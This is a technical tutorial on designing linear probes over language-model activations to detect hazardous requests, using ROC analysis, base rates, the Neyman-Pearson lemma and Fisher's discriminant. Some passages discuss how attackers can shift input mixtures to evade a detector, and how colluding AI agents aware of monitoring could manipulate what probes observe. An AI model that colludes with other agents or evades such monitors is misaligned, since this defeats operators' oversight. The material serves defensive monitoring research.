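# Fisher's discriminant, whitening and signal-detection theory for linear monitors of AI activations

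## Activation monitors and the terms of detection

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and raises an alarm when they resemble those that accompany some hazard. The hazard is whatever the monitor is meant to detect, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and everything else counts as benign. The simplest version is the linear monitor, or linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Designing one means choosing the weights and the threshold, a problem statisticians worked on long before language models existed.

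### From activation to score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Monitors usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues used the residual stream at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The length of the activation vector, $p$, is several thousand in large models.

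Given an activation $x$ and a vector of weights $w$, the score is

$$s = w^\top x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. With three coordinates, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5) and weights of (1, 0.5, −2) give a score of 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Doubling all the weights doubles every score, and doubling the threshold as well leaves every alarm where it was. So the length of $w$ is irrelevant and only the way it points matters, which is why people call it a direction. The score measures how far an activation lies along that direction, and the threshold cuts the space of activations in two with a flat boundary at right angles to it.

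Published formulas tend to look slightly more complicated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) add a constant to the weighted sum and pass the result through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Neither step changes which of two activations scores higher, so the weighted sum alone flags the same activations if the threshold is adjusted to match.

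The weights come from labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the usual baseline, which is to collect passages that people have marked as hazardous or benign, save the model's activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression. The regression looks for the weights that bring the sigmoid outputs closest to the labels, 1 for hazardous and 0 for benign. A cruder method sets $w$ to the average hazardous activation minus the average benign one. The two methods can give quite different directions from the same data.

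One request contains many tokens and so produces many scores. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages them over the whole request, whereas Cunningham and colleagues need a prediction at every token because they want to stop a harmful answer midway. The choice is related to the alarm unit, which is the unit of activity for which an operator handles one alarm: a token, a request, a conversation or an agent's whole task. For simplicity, suppose the unit is a request and each request yields one score.

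### Why the monitor is nearly free

Computing a score for each token takes $p$ multiplications and about as many additions, or a few thousand of each. The model itself performs roughly one multiplication per parameter per token, which is tens of billions for Llama-3.3-70B. The monitor needs no extra forward pass, because the model already computes the activations to answer the user. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read every exchange, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of comparable accuracy.

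Tillman and Mossing are right to put the word "free" in quotation marks, because a probe needs labelled data, possibly a lot of it. Nobody knows in advance what a given direction in activation space represents. With a language model, one can simply ask it in plain English to look for harassment, without giving any examples.

These monitors are attractive as a first check on misuse because they need little compute. Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyberattack requests in Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a separate language-model classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes newly added activation classifiers that can interrupt an unsafe answer during generation. Not all such probes are linear. Several of the designs Kramár and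 colleagues compare first send the activations through a small neural network.

### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

Cyber misuse is hard for any detector to identify because, as Kramár and colleagues note, harmful requests closely resemble the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems. The scores of the two classes overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. In a made-up example, five hazardous requests score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 2, and five benign requests score 7, 4, 3, 1 and 0.

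The hit rate is the share of hazards that raise an alarm. (Other names for it are true positive rate, recall and, in statistics, power.) The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign cases that raise one. With the threshold at 4.5, four of the five hazards set off the alarm, and so does the benign request that scored 7. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate 20%. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

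| Threshold | Hazards above it | Benign requests above it | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 9 | none | 20% | 0% |
| 7.5 | 9, 8 | none | 40% | 0% |
| 4.5 | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 7 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 9, 8, 6, 5, 2 | 7, 4, 3 | 100% | 60% |
| −1 | all five | all five | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate over all possible thresholds. The name comes from radar research. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no input raises an alarm, and rises to the top right, where every input does. A score that is no better than chance gives the diagonal between those corners, while a perfect score gives a curve that runs straight up the left edge and then along the top.

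AUROC is the area under that curve. It is also the probability that a randomly drawn hazard outscores a randomly drawn benign case, with ties counting half (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). The ten scores give 25 pairs of one hazard and one benign request. The hazards at 9 and 8 outscore all five benign requests, those at 6 and 5 outscore four each, and the one at 2 outscores two. The hazard therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scoring.

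An operator has to run the monitor at one threshold, though, and AUROC averages over all of them. Gao defines the operator's problem as maximizing the hit rate while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a budget $\alpha$. In the toy example, a budget of 20% permits the threshold of 4.5 and its 80% hit rate. With a budget of 10%, the benign request at 7 must not trigger an alarm, so the threshold has to rise to 7 or more and the hit rate falls to 40%. Such a drop can occur even when AUROC is high. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of the target cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

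### Base rates

False-alarm budgets in practice have to be far smaller than 20%, or even 10%, because hazards are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are hazardous, and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign requests, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,079 alarms in total, only about one in 126 is real.

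In general, with base rate $\pi$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Improving the hit rate barely changes the share of alarms that are real. If a monitor caught all 100 hazards with the same 1% false-alarm rate, still only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect. To make half the alarms real at an 80% hit rate, the designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.008%, or one benign request in 12,500.

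These inputs are all plausible. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, or close to one in 10,000, though this figure covers the model's answers rather than users' requests. The other two rates have a rough parallel in a different kind of monitor, in which Claude grades a conversation just after replying. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

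The harassment test set of Tillman and Mossing contains 149 positive passages and 373 negative ones, so more than a quarter of it is hazardous. On this set the same monitor, with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would be right in about 97% of its alarms. This result differs from the earlier one only because the proportion of hazards has changed. This is why a monitor is described by its hit rate and false-alarm rate, which do not depend on how common the hazard is, as long as the kinds of cases within each class stay the same.

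An operator may accept 125 false alarms for every real one if each alarm only triggers a second, more resource-intensive check, since that check still has to process only about 1% of the traffic. The operator will tolerate far fewer if an alarm blocks a user. In the trial that Cunningham and colleagues report, Anthropic's full system, which includes a linear probe, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

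### The shape of a cloud of activations

The budget constrains the threshold. The number of hazards the monitor catches within that budget depends on its direction and on how widely the activations spread along that direction.

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the idea. In this example, four benign activations lie at (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their mean, the average of each coordinate, is (0, 0), the centre of the four points. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from its mean. For the first coordinate that is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second has the same variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 2.24, and gives the typical spread in the original units.

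Variances alone miss the most obvious feature of this cloud, which is that it stretches along the rising diagonal. When the first coordinate is high, the second tends to be high too. Covariance captures this: multiply the two coordinates' deviations from their means at each point and take the average, which gives (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. A positive covariance means that the coordinates rise and fall together, a negative one that they move in opposite ways. The covariance matrix collects all these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

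$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix for activations of length $p$ has $p$ rows and $p$ columns. The within-class covariance is the covariance matrix of the activations in one class, calculated from their deviations from that class's mean.

The matrix also determines the spread along every slanted direction. A score with weights $w$ has variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is nine times the original vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back unchanged. A vector that the matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix point along the axes of the cloud, which are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. This cloud has variance 9 along its long axis and 1 along its short one, so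 its standard deviation is three times as large along the long axis.

We now add a hazardous class whose cloud has the same shape and whose mean is 3 units higher on the first coordinate and the same on the second. The natural monitor is $w$ = (1, 0), which uses only the coordinate on which the means differ. The gap between the mean scores is 3 and the standard deviation of the score is 2.24, so the means are 1.34 standard deviations apart. A monitor with $w$ = (1, −1) subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The gap is still 3, but the variance of the score falls to 5 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 2. Its standard deviation is then 1.41, so the means are 2.12 standard deviations apart. Subtracting the second coordinate helps, even though its mean is the same in both classes, because it shares most of its fluctuations with the first coordinate and the subtraction cancels them.

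So the difference between the class means is not always the best direction, and (1, −1) was only a guess. Which direction and threshold catch the most hazards within a given limit on false alarms? What must we assume about the two class distributions for that answer to hold?

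## The most powerful detector at a fixed false-alarm rate

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a more general version of this problem in 1933, in which the score doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The detector may raise an alarm on any set of observations, as long as its false-alarm rate stays within the budget $\alpha$, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the set that catches the most hazards. If the boundary of that set is flat, a linear monitor can do as well as any other detector.

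### The lemma and its proof

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability density of an activation $x$ in benign use and $p_1(x)$ its density among hazards. (When only a few observations are possible, the density is simply the probability of each.) A detector amounts to a region $R$ of activation space in which it raises an alarm. Adding up $p_0$ over the region gives the false-alarm rate $P_0(R)$, and adding up $p_1$ gives the hit rate $P_1(R)$. The task is to

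$$\text{maximize } P_1(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_0(R) \le \alpha.$$

The solution depends on the likelihood ratio,

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

which is how many times more probable the observation is under the hazard than under benign use. The lemma concerns the detector that raises an alarm wherever $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds a constant $\eta$, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$. No other detector within the budget has a higher hit rate. Statisticians call this the most powerful test.

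The proof takes a few lines, and this version follows Nowak (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Detectors*. Let $N$ be the alarm region of the likelihood-ratio detector and $T$ the region of any rival within the budget. Both detectors raise alarms where the regions overlap, so only the leftovers matter: $N \setminus T$, the part of $N$ outside $T$, and $T \setminus N$, the part of $T$ outside $N$. Then

$$P_1(N \setminus T) \;\ge\; \eta\,P_0(N \setminus T) \;\ge\; \eta\,P_0(T \setminus N) \;\ge\; P_1(T \setminus N).$$

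The left-hand inequality holds because $p_1$ is greater than $\eta p_0$ everywhere in $N$, and the right-hand one because $p_1$ is at most $\eta p_0$ everywhere outside $N$. The middle one holds because the false-alarm rate of $N$ equals the allowed limit and that of $T$ is no higher, so removing their overlap from both leaves $N$ with at least as much probability under $P_0$ as $T$. Adding $P_1(N \cap T)$ to both ends of the chain gives $P_1(N) \ge P_1(T)$.

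A particle-physics paper, *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), derives the same region with a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$. The method maximizes the hit rate minus $\eta$ times the false-alarm rate, which equals the total of $p_1(x) - \eta p_0(x)$ over the alarm region. That total is largest when the region contains exactly the points where the difference is positive, which are the points where $\Lambda(x) > \eta$.

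### Filling the budget

Suppose a monitor can distinguish only five patterns of activation, and we know how often each occurs in the two classes. The table lists them in order of likelihood ratio. The last two columns give the rates for a detector that flags the pattern in that row and all those above it.

| Pattern | Share of benign cases | Share of hazards | Likelihood ratio | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
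|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 32% | 16 | 2% | 32% |
| B | 2% | 28% | 14 | 4% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2 | 14% | 80% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 1 | 15% | 81% |
| E | 85% | 19% | 0.22 | 100% | 100% |

With a false-alarm budget of 4%, the best detector flags A and B and catches 60% of the hazards. Choosing patterns by their rarity in benign use would work poorly. D is the rarest pattern among benign cases, but it is just as rare among hazards, so flagging it would use a quarter of the budget to catch 1% of them. The last two columns trace the best possible ROC curve. Its slope on each segment is the likelihood ratio of the pattern just added, so the curve starts steep and flattens out.

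A false-alarm limit of 3% falls between two rows. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015) states the full lemma, which handles this case by randomizing. The detector flags every A and a random half of the Bs, for a hit rate of 46%. Without randomization, the best detector flags A and D. It catches only 33% and skips B, even though B's likelihood ratio is 14 times D's. The same problem arises in *TANGO* (2026), a paper on watermarks for AI-written text, where the detector counts matching pairs of tokens. Because a count is a whole number, the test is exactly optimal only at the false-alarm rates that some threshold attains. Activation scores vary almost continuously, so a designer can usually ignore the problem.

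Only the order of the likelihood ratios matters, so any score that always rises with the ratio is equally good, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out. The usual choice is the logarithm, because it turns products into sums. A linear monitor is the best possible detector at every false-alarm rate when $\log \Lambda(x)$ equals $w^\top x$ plus a constant, or at least rises whenever $w^\top x$ does.

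### Three ways to set the threshold

Neyman and Pearson's goal is not the only reasonable one. A designer could instead minimize the total share of wrong decisions. With base rate $\pi$, adding a point $x$ to the alarm region creates errors in proportion to $(1-\pi)p_0(x)$ and removes errors in proportion to $\pi p_1(x)$. The point belongs in the region when

$$\Lambda(x) > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

A Bayesian designer who assigns a loss $c_f$ to each false alarm and $c_m$ to each miss minimizes the expected loss by multiplying the right-hand side by $c_f/c_m$. All three designers use the same ratio and differ only in their thresholds.

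The difference can be large when hazards are rare. At a base rate of one in 10,000, minimizing total error means a likelihood-ratio threshold of 9,999. No pattern in the table has a ratio near that, so the monitor never raises an alarm, which makes it useless even though it is right 99.99% of the time. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 10 and the monitor flags A and B. But if the true base rate is one in 100,000, the threshold should be about 100, and the monitor again flags nothing. Fixing the false-alarm rate at 4% leads to flagging A and B in both cases, because finding the threshold requires only the benign distribution. The base rate still matters when an operator decides what false-alarm rate to accept.

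Zhao and colleagues give a medical example, using gene-expression data from 246 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The error to limit was classifying a high-risk patient as low-risk. A penalized logistic regression misclassified 53% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk ones. A classifier built to keep the first rate below 5% misclassified 3.8% of high-risk patients but 76% of low-risk ones, and its overall error rate was more than three times as high. Zhao and colleagues add that people may disagree about how much weight each error should get, or about whether it is morally acceptable to assign such weights at all.

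Ordinary training also picks a threshold, but it may not be one the operator would want. Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, trained a small neural network on two equally common Gaussian classes in four dimensions, with variance one in every direction and means one standard deviation apart. The network ended up almost exactly on the best possible curve, near the point where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, at about 31%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate on the same curve is only about 9%.

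### Neither distribution is known

The lemma assumes that the designer knows both $p_0$ and $p_1$, but nobody knows these densities for activations with thousands of coordinates. Aksoy and colleagues describe direct estimates of such densities as inefficient and unstable in high dimensions, and for rare hazards there may be few examples to estimate from.

Training a classifier avoids estimating the densities. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, minimizing cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression uses, yields a score that rises with the likelihood ratio. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) explains the connection. A linear probe is not that flexible, so if the true log-likelihood ratio is not linear in the activations, logistic regression will not be optimal even with unlimited data. The alternative is to assume a formula for the densities with only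 a few unknowns and estimate those. The detector is then optimal to the extent that the formula is right and the estimates are good.

Even with perfect knowledge, the guarantee covers only detectors that use the same $x$. A monitor that reads another layer, or the text itself, could catch more hazards at the same false-alarm rate.

### Many hazards, one detector

The lemma also requires all hazards to come from a single distribution. But a category such as "request for help with a cyberattack" covers malware, phishing, network intrusion and more, and each kind of request may produce different activations. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it specifies the distribution completely and composite if it allows several. Composite hypotheses are more typical in practice, according to *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019).

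When the alternatives differ only in signal strength, one test can be the most powerful against all of them. Nowak considers measurements with Gaussian noise. Their mean is zero under the benign hypothesis and some unknown positive number $\mu$ otherwise. The likelihood-ratio test compares the sum of the measurements with a threshold, and the threshold for a given false-alarm rate does not depend on $\mu$. The same test is therefore best for every positive $\mu$, which makes it uniformly most powerful. Similarly, the count in *TANGO* is the best statistic for a watermark of any strength, under the paper's approximations.

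Trouble starts when they differ in kind. Suppose half the hazards in the earlier table are malware requests and half are phishing requests, distributed as follows:

| Pattern | Benign | Malware | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 56% | 8% |
| B | 2% | 4% | 52% |
| C, D and E | 96% | 40% | 40% |

With a budget of 2%, the best detector flags A and catches 32% of hazards. Now let malware fall to a quarter of the total. Flagging A catches only 20%, while flagging B would catch 40%. Nothing about malware, phishing or benign requests has changed, only the proportions, and yet the best detector for the old mixture is now half as good as the best one for the new. (A budget of 4% pays for both patterns, and that detector is optimal for every mixture. The conflict appears only when the budget is tight.)

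Attackers who learn that A triggers the alarm can change the mixture by sending only phishing requests, of which the detector catches 8%. One defence is to use the minimax detector, the one with the highest worst-case detection rate. In this example it flags a random half of the As and a random half of the Bs. Its false-alarm rate is still 2%, and it catches 30% of malware and 30% of phishing, so attackers gain nothing by switching. On the original mixture, its detection rate is only two percentage points lower than the first detector's.

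Real attackers can also rewrite their requests, which changes the distributions themselves. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, apply the minimax criterion to AI agents that know they are being monitored. They caution that the solution is generally hard to find and may not exist unless there is a limit on how much the agents can manipulate what the monitor observes.

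The main problem Rose and colleagues study is also composite, because several AI agents work together and an unknown subgroup may be colluding. With four agents, there are 11 possible groups of two or more. The generalized likelihood-ratio test computes the likelihood ratio for every candidate group and uses the largest. Another approach is to average the ratios, weighted by how plausible each group is. Neither is sure to be uniformly most powerful, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is.

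Researchers studying collusion among AI agents give each agent a score from a linear probe and then combine the scores. If collusion raises the score of just one unknown agent, the generalized likelihood-ratio test uses the highest score. If it raises two of four scores equally and the baseline is unknown, the test uses the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two. Both results assume independent Gaussian scores, which the researchers do not expect to hold in general. In experiments with four open-weight models, no way of combining the scores was best across all tasks. Probes trained on agents instructed to collude transferred only partly to settings where collusion emerged without instructions, as one would expect if the two kinds of collusion have different distributions.

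### The lemma applied to hidden states

A detector justified by the lemma is optimal only under the distributions its designers assume. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) assumes one Gaussian per training dataset, after a small neural network has compressed the activations to 256 numbers. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.) The score is the distance to the nearest benign cluster minus the distance to the nearest malicious one, with each distance adjusted for the cluster's covariance. This score doesn't always rise with the likelihood ratio, although the paper presents it as doing so. For two Gaussians, the log-ratio is half the difference between the squared distances, plus a term that depends on the clusters' volumes. An input at distance 2 from the benign cluster and 1 from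 the malicious one gets the same score as an input at distances 10 and 9, but if the clusters have equal volume, the log-ratios are 1.5 and 9.5.

The detector still ranks inputs well, with an average AUROC of 98.6% on the vision-language model LLaVA. But the researchers chose a threshold that balanced several accuracy measures, not one that met a false-alarm budget, and the average false-alarm rate was 15.2%. In their tests, accuracy also depended heavily on knowing the hazard. On an attack that begins innocently and turns harmful over several messages, accuracy was 11.2% with no training examples and improved sharply with five to ten.

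Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, choose a distribution that leads directly to a linear detector. Their goal is to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. They have a language model read the text, average its activations over the last quarter of the tokens and the last eight layers, and rescale the result to length one, so that every text becomes a point $f$ on a sphere. (They also add a learned vector to the activations at an earlier layer to push the classes apart.) Each class then follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for points on a sphere:

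$$p_c(f) = C(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top f).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean direction of class $c$, and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the points cluster around it. If both classes have the same $\kappa$, the constant $C(\kappa)$ cancels and

$$\log \Lambda(f) = \kappa(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top f.$$

Since $\kappa$ only rescales the score, the most powerful detector projects the text onto the difference between the two mean directions and does not use the covariance.

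The covariance drops out because the von Mises-Fisher distribution is perfectly round, meaning that its density falls off equally fast in every direction away from the mean. In support of the model, Liang and Li report that activations have similar lengths before rescaling, that each class forms a single peak when projected onto its own mean direction, and that $\kappa$ is similar for the two classes. None of these checks tests for roundness. An elongated cloud can also form a single peak, and its elongation would make the plain mean difference a poor choice.

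At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Liang and Li's detector caught an average of 99% of AI-written texts when Llama-3.1-8B processed them and 19% when Gemma-2-9B did. Even the most powerful detector misses many texts when the classes overlap heavily, so the low figure does not prove that the distributional model is wrong. However, Liang and Li concede that a single von Mises-Fisher distribution per class may not capture the geometry across different kinds of text. The Gaussian classes of Aksoy and colleagues are also round, and the plain mean difference is again optimal. When Gaussian classes share an elongated shape, the likelihood ratio includes the inverse covariance, and the best direction is Fisher's discriminant.

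## Fisher's discriminant as the whitened detector for two Gaussian classes

Suppose benign activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_0$, and hazardous ones follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_1$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The two distributions then have the same shape and differ only by a shift of $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Telling them apart is mathematically the same as detecting a known signal in correlated noise, as a receiver does when it decides which of two messages came through a noisy channel. The derivation below follows Brown's (2011) lecture slides on that problem, *ECE531 Lecture 4a*.

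### The quadratic terms cancel

The density of class $c$ (0 for benign, 1 for hazardous) is

$$p_c(x) = C\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)\right),$$

where $C$ depends only on $\Sigma$, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$, the matrix that undoes multiplication by it. The product inside the exponent is a squared distance from the class mean, measured in standard deviations. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 10 along one of its axes, a step of 10 units along that axis counts as a distance of 1.

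Dividing $p_1$ by $p_0$ removes $C$, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is half the difference between the two squared distances:

$$\log\Lambda(x) = \tfrac12\left[(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_0) - (x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1)\right].$$

When multiplied out, each squared distance contains the term $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, which is the only part quadratic in $x$. It enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving

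$$\log\Lambda(x) = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac12\left(\mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1 - \mu_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0\right).$$

The second term is the same for every activation. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and the weights are

$$w_F = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

This is the Fisher direction. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other detector that uses the same activation, linear or not, detects more hazards at the same false-alarm rate. The quadratic terms in the log-likelihood ratio cancel only when the two classes have the same $\Sigma$.

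We can now find the best direction for the cloud with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, where the hazard raises only the first coordinate, by 3. Multiplying (3, 0) by the inverse covariance gives a vector proportional to (5, −4). Along this direction, the class means are 2.24 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.34 for the first coordinate alone and 2.12 for the guess of (1, −1). *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) gives a general formula. If a second coordinate has no mean difference but has correlation $\rho$ with the first, using both multiplies the separation by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ compared with using the first coordinate alone. Here the correlation is 4/5, so the factor is 1.67.

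### Sensitivity and the hit rate

The number of standard deviations between the two mean scores is called the sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime". For any direction $w$,

$$d'(w) = \frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

For the Fisher direction, the gap between the mean scores is $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the variance of the score turns out to be the same number. Its sensitivity is the square root of that number,

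$$\Delta = \sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

which is the largest $d'$ that any direction can have.

Under the Gaussian model, $d'$ determines the whole ROC curve. The scores of each class follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. To spend a false-alarm budget of $\alpha$, the designer puts the threshold $z$ standard deviations above the benign mean, where $z$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a budget of 1%, $z$ is 2.33, and for 0.1% it is 3.09. The hazardous mean lies $d'$ standard deviations above the benign one, so

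$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - z),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. The Fisher direction gives $\Phi(\Delta - z)$, the highest hit rate possible within the budget. Its threshold, as Wang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, write it out, is $w_F^\top\mu_0 + z\Delta$.

AUROC is the probability that a random hazard scores higher than a random benign case. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, in units of the within-class standard deviation, so AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$.

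| $d'$ | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

When $d'$ reaches 3, AUROC is already close to 1, but the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate is still far below 1. If one request in 10,000 is hazardous, a monitor with an 80% hit rate needs a false-alarm rate of 0.008% for half its alarms to be real. Achieving both rates requires a $d'$ of about 4.6, or an AUROC of 0.9995.

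These formulas are only a rough guide to real probes. For an AUROC of 0.91, they predict a hit rate of 33% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had roughly that AUROC on average, but caught about 43% of hazards at the same false-alarm rate. Averages over several test sets don't have to fall on the curve for a single pair of Gaussian classes, and the scores may not be Gaussian.

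### An example with one noisy coordinate

Take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, so that

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and put the benign mean at (0, 0). The hazard shifts the first coordinate by 10, but that is only one standard deviation. It shifts the second by 3, which is three standard deviations. The Fisher direction divides each difference by the variance of its coordinate, which gives (0.1, 3).

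| Direction | Weights | Gap between means | Standard deviation of score | $d'$ | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| Mean difference | (10, 3) | 109 | 100.04 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 11% |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| Fisher direction | (0.1, 3) | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 80% |

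The mean difference performs hardly better than the noisy coordinate alone. It gives that coordinate the larger weight because the class means are further apart there, so noise dominates the score. Discarding the noisy coordinate would raise the hit rate from 11% to 75%. The Fisher direction instead gives it a small weight, which adds another five percentage points. To catch 80% of hazards with the mean difference, the operator would have to accept a false-alarm rate of 40%.

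The monitors give different results for the activations (25, 0) and (0, 3). At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 233 for the mean difference and 7.36 for the Fisher direction. The activation (25, 0) scores 250 on the mean difference and sets off an alarm, although it is 12 times as probable under benign use as under the hazard. The activation (0, 3) is 55 times as probable under the hazard as under benign use. It scores 9 on both monitors, which is enough for an alarm only with the Fisher direction.

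### Fisher's own argument

Fisher reached this direction without a likelihood ratio. The worked example in Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, was botanical and used the length and width of the sepals and petals of irises, with 50 plants from each of three species. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, quotes the question that Fisher posed: which weighted sum of the four measurements makes the difference between two species' means largest relative to the standard deviation within a species? That ratio is $d'$. Textbooks usually square it, as Weisstein does in *Fisher's Criterion*, and maximize

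$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

The length of $w$ doesn't affect the ratio, so we can fix the gap $w^\top\delta$ at 1 and minimize the variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. With a Lagrange multiplier $c$ for the constraint, the function to minimize is $w^\top\Sigma w - 2c\,w^\top\delta$. Its minimum is where $\Sigma w = c\,\delta$, so $w = c\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is the Fisher direction again.

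Nothing in this argument requires Gaussian classes. It uses only the means and the within-class covariance, and if the two classes have different covariances, their weighted average can take the place of $\Sigma$. According to Mardia, Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution and brought in the normal distribution to calculate how often the rule would misclassify a plant. (Mardia later tested the iris measurements for skewness and heavy or light tails and found no significant departure from normality in any of the three species.)

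Without the Gaussian assumption, the result is much weaker. It covers only weighted sums, so a detector with a curved boundary may do better. Even among weighted sums, a higher $d'$ need not mean a higher hit rate. Consider a score that is 0 or 1 with equal probability in benign use and 1 or 2 with equal probability among hazards. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both classes, so $d'$ is 2. A threshold of 1.5 catches half the hazards with no false alarms. A Gaussian score with a $d'$ of 2.2 catches only 45% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Fisher's criterion ranks the Gaussian score higher, even though it is worse for an operator who can tolerate at most 1% false alarms.

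Two Gaussian classes may have proportional covariances, as when hazardous activations are more spread out than benign ones by the same factor in every direction. Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, observe that Fisher's direction then has the highest hit rate of any weighted sum at every false-alarm rate. But the best detector overall is no longer linear.

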